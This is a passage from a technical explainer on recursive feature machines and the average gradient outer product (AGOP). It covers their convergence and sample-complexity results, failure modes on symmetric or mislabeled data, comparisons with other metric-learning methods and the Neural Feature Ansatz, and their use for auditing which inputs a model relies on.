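Real data are noisy, and an RFM uses the same examples in every round, so errors could build up. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* that errors don't build up in one linear setting. The target is $y=Ex+\text{noise}$, where $E$ is a low-rank matrix, and the inputs are uncorrelated, have equal variance and rarely take extreme values.

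With infinite data, each direction develops independently. Let $s$ be the true strength of the outputs' response to a direction (a singular value of $E$), $f_t$ the fitted strength in round $t$, and $m_t$ the direction's weight in the metric. Starting from $m_0=1$,

$$f_t=s\,\frac{m_t}{m_t+\lambda},\qquad m_{t+1}=\sqrt{f_t^2+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty in the regression and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps every weight above zero. With $\lambda=0.3$ and $\epsilon=0.04$, which Cheng and colleagues use in one simulation, the weights are:

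| True strength $s$ | Start | After one update | After two | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first update reduces the irrelevant direction to the minimum weight, $\sqrt{\epsilon}=0.2$. This already separates relevant from irrelevant directions, and later updates only adjust the weights. But the weak direction ends up barely above the minimum even with unlimited data, so a feature that matters a little can look almost the same as one that doesn't matter at all.

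With high probability, the gap between the matrix learned from $n$ examples and its infinite-data version is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$ in every round, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. The proof shows that after enough rounds, each update shrinks any existing gap, so old errors don't accumulate.

The proof doesn't cover nonlinear predictors or correlated inputs, which can make the learned directions rotate from round to round. Cheng and colleagues ran the method on about a billion examples of web text, with 20,000 words as inputs. Nobody can compute the infinite-data path for real text, so they measured the gap against a run on a much larger sample. The gap shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, even though these data violate the proof's assumptions.

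### What a single kernel fit reveals

Kernel machines can represent nonlinear functions, but how complex a function they learn depends on the amount of data. Suppose there are $d$ inputs, each equal to 1 or −1 at random. With somewhat more than $d$ examples, kernel ridge regression learns only the linear part of the target. With somewhat more than $d^2$ examples, it also learns products of two inputs, and so on. Accurately predicting a target of degree four with 100 inputs would take on the order of $100^4$, or 100 million, examples.

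Finding the relevant directions can take far fewer. In their 2026 proof, Zhu and colleagues show that the AGOP of the fitted predictor approximates the AGOP of the simple part that the predictor has learned. If this simple part varies along every relevant direction, the top $r$ eigenvectors recover the central subspace. One of their test targets is

$$z+\frac{z^4-6z^2+3}{\sqrt{24}},$$

where $z$ is a hidden weighted sum of 100 inputs. The fourth-degree part is hard to learn, but the linear term depends on the same $z$ and reveals its weights. The number of examples needed to find the direction is therefore only slightly above the order of 100, ignoring constant factors.

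The next metric then stretches the recovered directions relative to the others, by a factor that grows with $d$. In simulations, this lowered the prediction error over five rounds. Zhu and colleagues prove that this stretching occurs, but only conjecture how much it improves the second fit. Their proof also requires that no single input dominate the hidden directions, and that the kernel be smooth. The smoothness condition excludes the Laplace kernel, a common choice for RFMs, although their simulations included it.

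The harder case is a target whose simple part leaves out some of the relevant inputs. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, study it with a relative of the RFM called IRKM, which keeps only one weight per input. One of their examples is

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

For inputs of 1 and −1, the average squared slope along an input is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that contain it:

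| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full function | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear part only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A first fit that captures only the linear part does not detect $x_3$ or $x_4$. Once the metric has shrunk the other inputs relative to $x_1$ and $x_2$, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ is nearly as easy to learn as a term with one unknown input. The method can then detect $x_3$, and later $x_4$ in the same way. In a simulation with 500 inputs, IRKM found both within ten rounds.

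The difficulty of such a function depends on its leap complexity, the smallest $k$ for which some ordering of the terms has each term add at most $k$ new inputs. The example has a leap complexity of 1, while $x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has 2. IRKM needs slightly more than $d^{\,k-1/2}$ examples. With $d=500$ inputs and ignoring constant factors, that means about 22 examples for $k=1$, 11,000 for $k=2$ and 5.6 million for $k=3$.

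With too little data, the method finds only some of the relevant inputs. If it has only enough examples to learn leaps of 1, it learns the first three terms of $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_3x_4x_6$ but misses the last, because that term introduces $x_4$ and $x_6$ together. The weights would then identify only three of the five relevant inputs, and nothing in them would show that two are missing.

Unlike a standard RFM, IRKM keeps only one weight per input, draws new examples in every round, rescales the weights to a fixed total, and adds a small constant to each weight so that no input is permanently dropped. Zhu and colleagues found the last three changes essential in their experiments on functions of this kind, so their guarantee doesn't extend to an RFM that lacks them.

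### Modular arithmetic

Modular arithmetic is a hard test of feature learning because no small set of directions is enough to solve it. Mallinar and colleagues trained RFMs to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 61. They represented each number as a list of 61 entries, with a 1 in the position of its value and zeros elsewhere, so a pair of numbers gives 122 inputs. Accuracy on unseen sums stayed near zero for about eight rounds, then jumped to 100%. The error on the correct answer's output was also flat at first, so averaging over the 61 outputs doesn't explain the flat start.

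The final feature matrix for addition and subtraction has a simple form:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}A&C^{\top}\\C&A\end{pmatrix}.$$

The block $A$ has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else, so it treats all 61 values of a number alike. The block $C$ links the values of one number to the values of the other, and it is circulant: each row repeats the row above, shifted one place to the right and wrapped around. For numbers modulo 3, it would look like this:

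$$C=\begin{pmatrix}c_0&c_1&c_2\\c_2&c_0&c_1\\c_1&c_2&c_0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every entry depends only on the difference between its row and column, so 61 numbers describe all 3,721 entries. Some of the learned matrices have stripes that run along the opposite diagonals instead.

For multiplication and division, the matrix shows no obvious pattern until someone reorders its rows and columns. Every nonzero number modulo 61 is a power of 2, and multiplying two powers of 2 adds their exponents. The same is true modulo 5, where 4 is $2^2$, 3 is $2^3$, and their product is $2^5=32$, which leaves a remainder of 2. Sorting the rows and columns by exponent turns multiplication into addition, and the stripes appear. A reader who didn't know this number theory might conclude that the matrix was unreadable.

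To test whether the stripes account for the accuracy, Mallinar and colleagues filled a matrix of this form with random numbers and used it to transform the inputs. With the transformed inputs, an ordinary kernel machine, which learns no features, outperformed the RFM on addition and multiplication. The values in $C$ therefore matter little, as long as they follow the pattern.

Fourier analysis explains why the pattern helps. The discrete Fourier transform represents a number $a$ as a set of clock hands, with hand $k$ turned by $k\cdot a/p$ of a full circle, where $p$ is the modulus. Multiplying the hands for two numbers adds their angles:

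$$e^{-2\pi i ka/p}\;e^{-2\pi i kb/p}=e^{-2\pi i k(a+b)/p}.$$

The result is the set of clock hands for $a+b$, and wraparound is automatic because a full turn returns a hand to where it began. The Fourier transform diagonalizes every circulant matrix, so a kernel with circulant blocks acts on each hand separately.

Mallinar and colleagues prove that a quadratic kernel with suitable circulant blocks performs exactly this calculation. Their proof assumes that the training data include every possible pair, and it uses a separate feature matrix for each output. They conjecture that the same mechanism operates in an RFM, which is trained on only some of the pairs and shares one matrix among all outputs.

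Mallinar and colleagues measured how far $C$ was from circulant and how similar the whole matrix was to its final version. Both measures showed the matrix making steady progress during the flat rounds. But the first requires knowing the pattern in advance and the second requires having finished the run, so someone working on a new problem couldn't use either to judge whether a few more rounds would help.

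### Training data that are too symmetric

Those experiments used random training sets. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* shows that a carefully chosen training set can prevent the sudden improvement. In one experiment, the researchers held out all 61 sums of a number with itself, such as 7 + 7, and trained an RFM on the other 3,660, which make up 98% of all possible examples. The RFM got essentially none of the held-out sums right. When they moved one random sum out of the training set, accuracy rose to 98%.

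| Kernel and task | Random pairs removed from training | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, addition | 0 | 0% |
| | 1 | 98% |
| Quadratic, addition | 0 | 0% |
| | 100 | 62% |
| | 200 | 91% |
| Gaussian, multiplication | 0 | 0% |
| | 10 | 13% |
| | 20 | 98% |
| Quadratic, multiplication | 0 | 0% |
| | 100 | 65% |
| | 200 | 97% |

Without doubles such as 7 + 7, the training set for addition consists entirely of mirrored pairs, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. The learned matrix then has large entries only where they encode swapping the two numbers or leaving them in place, rather than the full set of stripes. The swap is a real property of addition and easy to read from the matrix, but it doesn't help with 7 + 7, which stays the same when its numbers are swapped.

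Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers removed training pairs together with their mirror images, accuracy stayed near zero no matter how many they removed. They also started an RFM from the swap-only matrix and trained it on a random half of the sums modulo 29. It got an unseen sum right exactly when that sum's mirror image was in the training set.

Nobody has proved that symmetry must cause this failure. Starting the RFM from a matrix that encodes a different symmetry of addition also restored 100% accuracy, without breaking the symmetry of the data. Few datasets outside mathematics are this symmetric, so exactly the same failure is unlikely with house prices or photographs. But the experiment shows that a feature matrix can be readable and correct in what it shows, and still lack what the model needs to generalize.

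### Wrong labels and repeated examples

RFMs are much more sensitive to wrong labels than neural networks. *K-Inverse-RFM*, a 2025 master's thesis, tests both on arithmetic modulo 61 after corrupting between 2% and 32% of the training labels. The neural networks' accuracy on unseen examples stayed above 80%. The RFM's accuracy fell quickly, and at 32% corruption it was 68 percentage points lower than the networks'.

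The thesis attributes most of this gap to the features. In one experiment, a Laplace kernel machine used the first-layer features of a neural network trained with 16% of labels corrupted. It was almost perfectly accurate on addition at every level of corruption, and more accurate than the network itself. Random circulant features also helped considerably. Kernel regression can therefore be accurate despite many wrong labels if it has good features, but the AGOP did not find them in corrupted data.

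A likely reason is that the standard RFM in these tests had a ridge penalty of only 0.00001, so it reproduced nearly every training label, including the wrong ones. To do that, the fitted function has to change abruptly near each mislabeled point. The AGOP includes those steep gradients in its average, so the next metric stretches distances along their directions.

The thesis proposes a modified method, also called K-Inverse-RFM. It multiplies the labels by the inverse of the similarity table before fitting the predictor, and it averages the AGOP over several rounds, giving less weight to rounds with high training error. On average, the method closed 64% of the gap to neural networks, and it performed about as well as they did up to 14% corruption. It also used a ridge penalty of 0.01, a thousand times the standard RFM's, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the wrong labels less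 closely.

Repeated examples cause a different problem. In the thesis, sampling training pairs with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others never, sharply reduced the RFM's accuracy but left the neural networks' accuracy steady. Deleting the duplicates made almost no difference to the RFM. Its accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of distinct pairs, so counting repeated rows overstates how much data an RFM has to learn from.

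### No signal and false signal

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) proposes an alternative to the AGOP update, which gets all its information from the slopes of the current fit. If those slopes are no larger along the relevant directions than along the others, the new metric weights all directions about equally, and the next fit starts with no more information about which ones matter. This happens with the product $x_1x_2x_3$ when there are too few examples, because no single input or pair of inputs is correlated with it. With 500 inputs, IRKM would need 5.6 million examples, more than most tabular datasets contain.

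A run can pick up the signal before its accuracy improves. In modular arithmetic, the early fits were no better than guessing, but their slopes already contained traces of the stripes, and repeated rounds strengthened them. Early accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish such a run from one that will never improve.

The alternation also amplifies false signals, because a slope that comes from a wrong label or a coincidence counts as much as a real one. Adding a small constant to the weights stops the method from permanently discarding a real feature, but it doesn't remove a false one. Drawing new examples in each round helps somewhat, because random errors in one batch are unlikely to recur in the next. Cheng and colleagues show that a linear RFM can safely reuse its data under their assumptions, but no comparable guarantee exists for the full nonlinear method.

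More data from the same source doesn't help when the misleading pattern is present throughout that source. For example, an RFM trained on more photographs from the collection used in the lipstick experiment would probably pick out the eyes again.

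## How do its features compare with those of other kernel methods and of neural networks?

The AGOP update is one of several rules for fitting a kernel's metric to data. Different rules can produce different metrics from the same data, so a reader needs to know what each rule optimizes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues designed the RFM to copy how they believe neural networks learn features. If they are right, an auditor could fit an RFM to a network's training data and inspect the RFM's feature matrix instead of the network's weights.

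### Earlier methods based on slopes

Statisticians used derivatives to find relevant directions decades before the RFM. The method of average derivatives, which Härdle and Stoker published in 1989, averages the gradients without squaring them. The method of principal Hessian directions finds the eigenvectors of the average matrix of second derivatives. Both methods can miss a relevant input. In the earlier example $x_1^2+0.3x_2$, average derivatives miss $x_1$, and the average second-derivative matrix, $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$, misses $x_2$.

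The closest predecessor is a 2001 method by Hristache, Juditsky and colleagues. As Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe it, the method estimates the function and its gradient, uses them to identify the relevant subspace, and repeats. Alternating between a fit and its gradients is therefore older than the RFM. The main difference is the predictor. The 2001 method uses a kernel smoother, which in its simplest form predicts a weighted average of the training labels:

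$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}.$$

Kernel regression predicted $465,000 for the house with similarity 0.8 to one that sold for $400,000 and 0.625 to one that sold for $600,000. The smoother predicts about $488,000. Its prediction is a similarity-weighted average of the training prices, so it always stays within their range. Kernel regression can predict prices outside that range because it solves for its coefficients, which can be negative.

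### Methods that optimize a score

Automatic relevance determination (ARD) comes from Gaussian processes, which treat the unknown function as random and use the kernel as the correlation between its values at two inputs. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average prediction of a Gaussian process is the kernel ridge formula with $\lambda=\sigma^2$. ARD gives each input its own weight, so $M$ is diagonal, and chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Leaving out constants, it minimizes

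$$y^{\top}\bigl(K_M+\sigma^2I\bigr)^{-1}y+\log\det\bigl(K_M+\sigma^2I\bigr).$$

The first term is smaller when the metric separates inputs with different labels. The second is smaller when the metric keeps inputs similar, which gives a smoother function. Suppose two houses are priced at +1 and −1 relative to the average, and $\sigma^2=0.1$. Lowering their similarity from 0.5 to 0 reduces the first term from 3.33 to 1.82 and raises the second from −0.04 to 0.19. The sum falls from 3.29 to 2.01, so ARD would accept the change.

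A 2023 workshop paper, *On Feature Learning of Recursive Feature Machines and Automatic Relevance Determination*, compares ARD with an RFM that keeps only the diagonal of the AGOP. Both methods select inputs by weighting them. Their weights correlated highly on various tabular datasets but less on others, so a ranking of inputs depends partly on the method. The paper also gives cases where an RFM with the full matrix outperformed both diagonal methods.

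Other methods choose the metric by directly minimizing the prediction error. *Discriminative Learning of Similarity and Group Equivariant Representations* (2018) describes one by Weinberger and Tesauro, which writes $M=L^{\top}L$ and adjusts $L$ to reduce the squared error of a kernel smoother. According to *Asymmetric kernel in Gaussian Processes for learning target variance* (2018), the method uses the leave-one-out error, which is computed by predicting each point without using its own label. Otherwise, the method could reduce the error to zero by stretching all distances until each prediction depended only on that point's own label.

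With kernel ridge regression, the penalty on the size of the function does a similar job. *A Theory of Feature Learning in Kernel Models* (2023) minimizes

$$J(M)=\lambda\,y^{\top}\bigl(K_M+n\lambda I\bigr)^{-1}y,$$

the lowest value the ridge objective can reach with metric $M$. Apart from a constant factor, this is the first term of the ARD score with $\sigma^2=n\lambda$. In simulations, the minimizing matrix tended to have low rank even though nothing in the objective penalized rank. *Kernel Regression with Sparse Metric Learning* (2017) instead adds an explicit sparsity penalty on $M$ to the error of kernel regression.

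Minimizing the ridge objective can also produce a metric that memorizes the labels. In *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) analyze classification with the table of similarities free to vary. The table that minimizes the objective has 1 for every pair in the same class and 0 for every other pair. If the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as examples, some choice of $M$ can produce a table arbitrarily close to this one. This holds for any labels, including random ones, so a low objective on linearly independent inputs is no evidence that the metric has found real features.

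Beaglehole and colleagues argue informally that an RFM also lowers this objective, because the AGOP removes variation in directions that don't matter. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* supports a similar interpretation for some kernels, with an added penalty on the size of the weights. Neither argument proves that every AGOP update lowers the objective.

Multiple kernel learning keeps several fixed kernels and learns how much each one counts:

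$$K(x,z)=\sum_m \eta_m K_m(x,z),\qquad \eta_m\ge 0.$$

The usual versions fit the weights $\eta_m$ together with the predictor. If one kernel compares houses by location and another by size, the weights show how much each group of columns counts, but not which column within a group matters.

*Diversity-Aware Recursive Feature Multiple Kernel Learning* (2026) uses RFM kernels to add that detail. It selects a set of kernels that are individually good and different from one another. Finding the best set is computationally intractable, so the method solves a linear approximation. It outperformed nine other multiple kernel methods on 12 benchmark datasets. But a reader has to examine several feature matrices instead of one.

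| Method | What it optimizes or computes | Order of steps | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hristache and Juditsky's method | Gradients of a smoothed fit | Alternating | The relevant subspace |
| ARD | Probability of the labels | Joint | One weight per input |
| Direct minimization | Prediction error, sometimes with a penalty | Joint | The matrix $M$ |
| Multiple kernel learning | Prediction error over kernel weights | Usually joint | One weight per kernel |
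| RFM kernels with selection | Input importance, then quality and diversity | Staged | The chosen kernels and their feature weights |
| RFM | AGOP of the latest fit | Alternating | The matrix $M$ |

All of these methods store the metric or kernel weights separately from the predictor's coefficients. Inspecting the features doesn't require an RFM's alternating fit, since ARD fits everything jointly and gives a shorter list to read. The AGOP's practical advantage is that it gives a full matrix from a formula, without a search over every entry.

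### The Neural Feature Ansatz

A network's first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix $W$, which changes the distances between inputs just as a learned metric with $M=W^{\top}W$ does. The Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer) states that, in a trained network,

$$W^{\top}W\propto G^{\alpha},$$

where $G$ is the network's own AGOP and $\alpha$ is a positive power. The same relation is supposed to hold at deeper layers, with slopes taken with respect to that layer's inputs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues stated it with $\alpha=1$ in their preprint, and Mallinar and colleagues use 1/2.

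The simplest proof covers a network that trains only its first layer, on one example $x$, starting from $W=0$. Every training step adds a multiple of $x$ to each row of $W$, so $W$ always has the form $vx^{\top}$ and $W^{\top}W$ is proportional to $xx^{\top}$. The network's gradient with respect to its input is $W^{\top}$ times another vector, so it is a multiple of $x$, and its outer product is also proportional to $xx^{\top}$. With more examples, different inputs change the weights in different directions, and this argument fails after the first step.

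The table lists the main settings with proofs. The proofs for the first five are by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, and the proof for the last is in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025).

| Network | Layers trained | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any depth and activation | First | One example, first layer starts at zero |
| Any depth and activation | First, for one step | First layer starts at zero |
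| Two linear layers | First | Second layer random and fixed |
| Two linear layers | Both, for two steps | First layer starts at zero |
| ReLU, any depth | First layer arbitrary | Infinitely wide random upper layers, normally distributed inputs |
| Any number $L$ of linear layers | All | Matched starting weights or weight decay, $\alpha=1/L$ |

ReLU is a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, and weight decay is a penalty that keeps weights small. Usually, a nonlinear network trains all its layers together for many steps, which none of these settings covers. The ReLU result also holds for any first layer, including one that has learned nothing. In that result, the random upper layers pass on whatever the first layer contains, so the match doesn't show that training put useful features into it.

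The power $1/L$ arises because the layers' effects multiply. Suppose each of $L$ linear layers multiplies a direction by $s$. The network's slope along that direction is $s^L$, so the AGOP contains $s^{2L}$, while the first layer's $W^{\top}W$ contains only $s^2$. If one direction has 100 times the AGOP value of another, their ratio in the first-layer matrix is 10 to 1 in a two-layer network and 2.5 to 1 in a five-layer one. The weights in a deep network can therefore make inputs look more equally important than they are.

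### How closely the weights match the slopes

In the broadest test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on each of 121 tabular classification tasks. They initialized the first layer's weights near zero and correlated the entries of each layer's $W^{\top}W$ with those of its AGOP. The median correlation was above 0.85. A correlation of 0.85 leaves about 28% of the variation among entries unexplained.

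Results on images vary more. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations above 0.9 in every convolutional layer of AlexNet and VGG13, two standard image classifiers. Beaglehole and colleagues measured an average of 0.74 across layers and repeated runs for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and for a residual network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. These values are far above chance, which they put at no more than about 0.04 for single directions in layers of this size. But at a similarity of 0.74, the best multiple of the AGOP leaves about 45% of the squared size of $W^{\top}W$ unexplained.

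Similarity can also be high before training. In an experiment with five linear layers, Tansley and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterwards, using the power 1/5. Random starting weights give matrices close to multiples of the identity, and any two such matrices are similar. Radhakrishnan and colleagues guard against this by subtracting the starting weights and by comparing each trained matrix with its initial version.

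Tansley and colleagues also give an exact counterexample. Let the target be $[x_1]_+ + [x_2]_+$, where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero, and let each combination of signs be equally common. A network with two ReLU units, one per input, computes it perfectly. The two matrices are

$$W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

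The off-diagonal entries of $G$ come from the quarter of the data where both inputs are positive and both slopes are 1. The ansatz fails because no positive power of $G$ is proportional to the identity. Adding a third unit with input $x_1+x_2$ and an output weight of zero leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes $W^{\top}W$ to $4G$ and makes the ansatz hold exactly. An auditor who wants to find out what a prediction depends on should therefore prefer the network's AGOP to its weights.

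The AGOP also has a limitation, because it measures how sensitive a function is to an input, not how much that input contributes to the output. Tansley and colleagues consider the target $\tfrac1n\cos(n^2x_1)+x_2$. With $n=10$, the first term has an amplitude of only 0.1, but it oscillates so fast that the average squared slope is about 50 along $x_1$, compared with 1 along $x_2$. A model that ignored $x_1$ and predicted $x_2$ would never be wrong by more than 0.1, but the diagonal entry for $x_1$ in its AGOP would be 0 instead of about 50.

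### The Features at Convergence Theorem

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* replaces the guess with a relation that follows from the end of training. Training with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ stops changing $W$ when the pull of the data balances the pull towards zero. Let $h_i$ be the layer's input for example $i$, and $\ell_i$ the loss (the measure of error) on that example. The balance is

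$$\lambda W+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial (Wh_i)}\,h_i^{\top}=0.$$

Multiplying from the left by $W^{\top}$ turns each derivative into a slope of the loss with respect to the layer's input, and rearranging gives

$$W^{\top}W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(\nabla_{h}\ell_i\bigr)\,h_i^{\top}.$$

Suppose a model $f(x)=wx$ learns from one example with $x=1$ and $y=1$, with half the squared error as its loss and $\lambda=0.25$. Training converges to $w=0.8$, with an error of −0.2. The slope of the loss with respect to the input is $-0.2\times0.8=-0.16$. Multiplying this by the input, 1, and dividing by $-\lambda$ gives 0.64, which is $w^2$. The theorem therefore uses the slope of the loss times the input, whereas the AGOP uses the product of two slopes of the output. An example that the model fits perfectly contributes nothing to the theorem's formula, because the slope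 of its loss is zero.

The theorem needs no adjustable exponent. In trained networks of linear layers, its matrix had a similarity of at least 0.999 to $W^{\top}W$ at every depth tested. In five-layer ReLU networks trained on images, the matrix generally matched the weights better than the AGOP did.

The paper also constructs a case where the ansatz fails badly. The target is $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, and all but about one in 100,000 examples are the point $(1,1,0,0)$. At that point, the prediction has slopes of 0.02 along $x_1$ and $x_2$ and none along $x_3$ and $x_4$, so the AGOP consists almost entirely of the first pair. The weights go mostly to the second pair, whose product has a coefficient 50 times as large. The AGOP's similarity to $W^{\top}W$ was below 0.068, against 0.994 for the theorem's matrix. The AGOP still correctly shows which inputs affect predictions on typical data, but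 an auditor who used it to check rare inputs would miss the part of the network that handles them.

The theorem requires weight decay and applies only once training has converged. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the theorem's matrix and the weights was low for most of training and then rose sharply near the end. The theorem describes the final features but doesn't explain how the network arrived at them.

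The same paper puts the new relation to work as an RFM update, replacing the AGOP with a symmetric version of the theorem's matrix. Average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets hardly changed:

| Update rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Theorem's matrix | 85.22% |
| Theorem's matrix, averaged with the previous round | 84.99% |
| AGOP | 85.10% |
| No feature learning | 83.71% |

Learning features added more than a point, and the choice of rule mattered about a tenth as much. For certain kernels, the paper traces the agreement to the matrices' formulas, which add up the same terms over pairs of training points and differ only in how they weight each pair. On modular arithmetic, both rules reached 100% accuracy from the same training data but learned different matrices, so a model's accuracy doesn't establish that its feature matrix is the only one that would have worked.

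Changing the method can affect a model's robustness as well as its accuracy. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, modify the RFM to favor predictors whose gradient at each training point lines up with the point itself, treated as a vector. On tabular data, the modified RFM was more robust to small adversarial changes to the inputs than a standard RFM.

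### Deep and convolutional versions

A standard RFM learns one linear transformation of the input, which corresponds at most to a network's first layer. Deep RFM stacks several such transformations. In the version that Beaglehole and colleagues study, each layer fits kernel ridge regression to its data, computes the AGOP, multiplies the data by the square root of that matrix and applies an untrained random nonlinear map. The result becomes the next layer's data. Fitting a later layer never changes an earlier one, so the layers are not trained jointly as they are in a network.

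Deep RFM reproduces neural collapse, a pattern in which a classifier's deeper layers move all training examples of a class to nearly the same point and spread the classes evenly apart. After 18 layers, the collapse was almost complete on both the digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The AGOP step caused all of the tightening within classes, and the random map partly undid it.

A linear predictor shows how the AGOP can pull examples with the same label together. If $f(x)=\beta^{\top}x$ fits every label exactly, its AGOP is $\beta\beta^{\top}$. Multiplying a training example by this matrix gives $\beta\beta^{\top}x=\beta y$, which depends only on the label. In trained networks, Beaglehole and colleagues found that most of the tightening likewise came from the part of the weights that determines $W^{\top}W$, not from the activation.

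Depth makes the matrices harder for an auditor to read. The first matrix describes columns or pixels, but the second describes random mixtures of them, which have no names. Once the classes have collapsed, the representation of a training example contains little except its label, so there are no intermediate features to examine.

Beaglehole and colleagues describe ConvRFM, which adapts the method to images. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so ConvRFM averages the outer products of slopes over small patches. For 3 by 3 color patches, the feature matrix has 27 rows and 729 entries, far fewer than a matrix over whole images needs. Its top eigenvectors resemble edge detectors. A matrix learned from photographs of house numbers also picked out edges in unrelated photographs of objects.

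These features are easy to recognize but reveal little about a particular classifier, since models for many tasks detect edges. The same patch matrix also applies at every position, so it can't show whether a face classifier relies on the eyes or the lips.

Deep ConvRFM repeats the procedure over several layers. The table gives test accuracy for both versions, the same kind of kernel without feature learning, and a corresponding network with three convolutional layers.

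| Dataset | Fixed kernel | ConvRFM | Deep ConvRFM | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 81.38% | 85.02% | 87.28% | 84.48% |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 67.74% | 67.97% | 67.97% | 64.90% |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 37.64% | 37.64% | 37.64% | 29.78% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 91.76% | 93.02% | 93.02% | 93.35% |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 86.01% | 86.73% | 87.60% | 88.35% |

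Learning features helped most on house numbers, but it added almost nothing on CIFAR-10 and nothing on CIFAR-100, where the fixed kernel already beat the small network. That network is also a weak baseline, because SimpleNet, a larger convolutional network that Beaglehole and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, had reached more than 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Scaling up the kernels is slow. Computing one of the more effective convolutional kernels for CIFAR-10 can take 300 to 500 hours on a graphics processor, before any feature learning.

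### Whether an RFM can stand in for a network

An RFM can suggest what a network relies on, but it can't replace examining the network itself. The ansatz compares a network's weights with the same network's slopes, so even a perfect match wouldn't guarantee that a separate model, trained differently on the same data, learned the same features.

The best direct evidence comes from 12 classification tasks on face photographs, where Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a correlation above 0.99 between the top eigenvector of the RFM's feature matrix and that of the network's first-layer matrix. In the lipstick task, both models relied more on the eyes than the lips, so an auditor could have found the network's problem by inspecting the RFM. Even with nearly the same top eigenvector, the models could still differ in every weaker direction and in all the deeper layers.

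Agreement is also least reliable when the data are flawed, which is when an audit matters most. Wrong labels damage an RFM's features far more than a network's. *K-Inverse-RFM* also left out training pairs in seven systematic ways, such as removing every pair containing a number below 10, and found that the network was more accurate on modular multiplication in six of the seven cases.

The encoding of the inputs matters too. *K-Inverse-RFM* also represented each number by its remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7, so that 23 became (2, 3, 2). Both models struggled, but the network did better overall. In the test with wrong labels, a kernel machine given the network's first-layer features had matched or beaten the network. With the new encoding, it was still less accurate than the network on multiplication, so part of what the network had learned lay in its deeper layers. The first-layer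 features also included the network's nonlinear activation, which no feature matrix can express because $M$ only rescales and mixes the original inputs.

An auditor who can compute a network's gradients doesn't need to fit an RFM as a stand-in, because the AGOP can be computed for any differentiable model. The network's own AGOP measures how the predictions under audit change with the inputs. Fitting an RFM makes more sense when it can replace the network as the deployed model, because its feature matrix is then used to compute each prediction.

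## What can an auditor learn from the feature matrix?

The diagonal of a feature matrix ranks single inputs by how strongly the prediction responds to each, and the top eigenvectors show which combinations of inputs have the most effect. Engineers have long computed the same matrix for simulations to find out which settings matter. Constantine and Diaz (2015) note in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* that its diagonal is already a standard measure of sensitivity. On two small models, of a piston and an electrical circuit, the diagonal ranked the inputs much as other standard measures did. Eigenvectors are harder to use. Constantine and Diaz ask what a climate scientist should do after learning that three times a cloud parameter plus two times a radiation parameter is an important combination.

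The two readings can disagree, because each diagonal entry adds up contributions from every eigenvector:

$$M_{jj}=\sum_k \lambda_k\,v_{kj}^2,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the $k$-th eigenvalue and $v_{kj}$ is the entry for input $j$ in the $k$-th eigenvector. Suppose a model computes $1.73\,|x_1|+1.41\,(x_2+x_3)$ and $x_1$ is positive as often as it is negative. Its AGOP is

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&2&2\\0&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

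The input $x_1$ has the largest diagonal entry, but the top eigenvector, (0, 0.71, 0.71) with eigenvalue 4, gives $x_1$ zero weight. An auditor who looked only at the top eigenvector would miss the most important single input.

### Shortcuts in photographs

The best-known audits examined neural networks, not recursive feature machines. Radhakrishnan and colleagues plotted the diagonals of the first-layer weight matrix and the AGOP as images in which bright areas mark the pixels that affect the prediction most.

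In one experiment, researchers planted a shortcut by adding a star of 7 by 8 pixels to the upper left corner of 1,000 photographs of planes and trucks. The star was gold on the trucks and black on the planes. After training, the diagonal of the feature matrix was bright only at the star. In another experiment, they joined each of 50,000 small photographs to a handwritten digit, and the network relied mainly on the digit.

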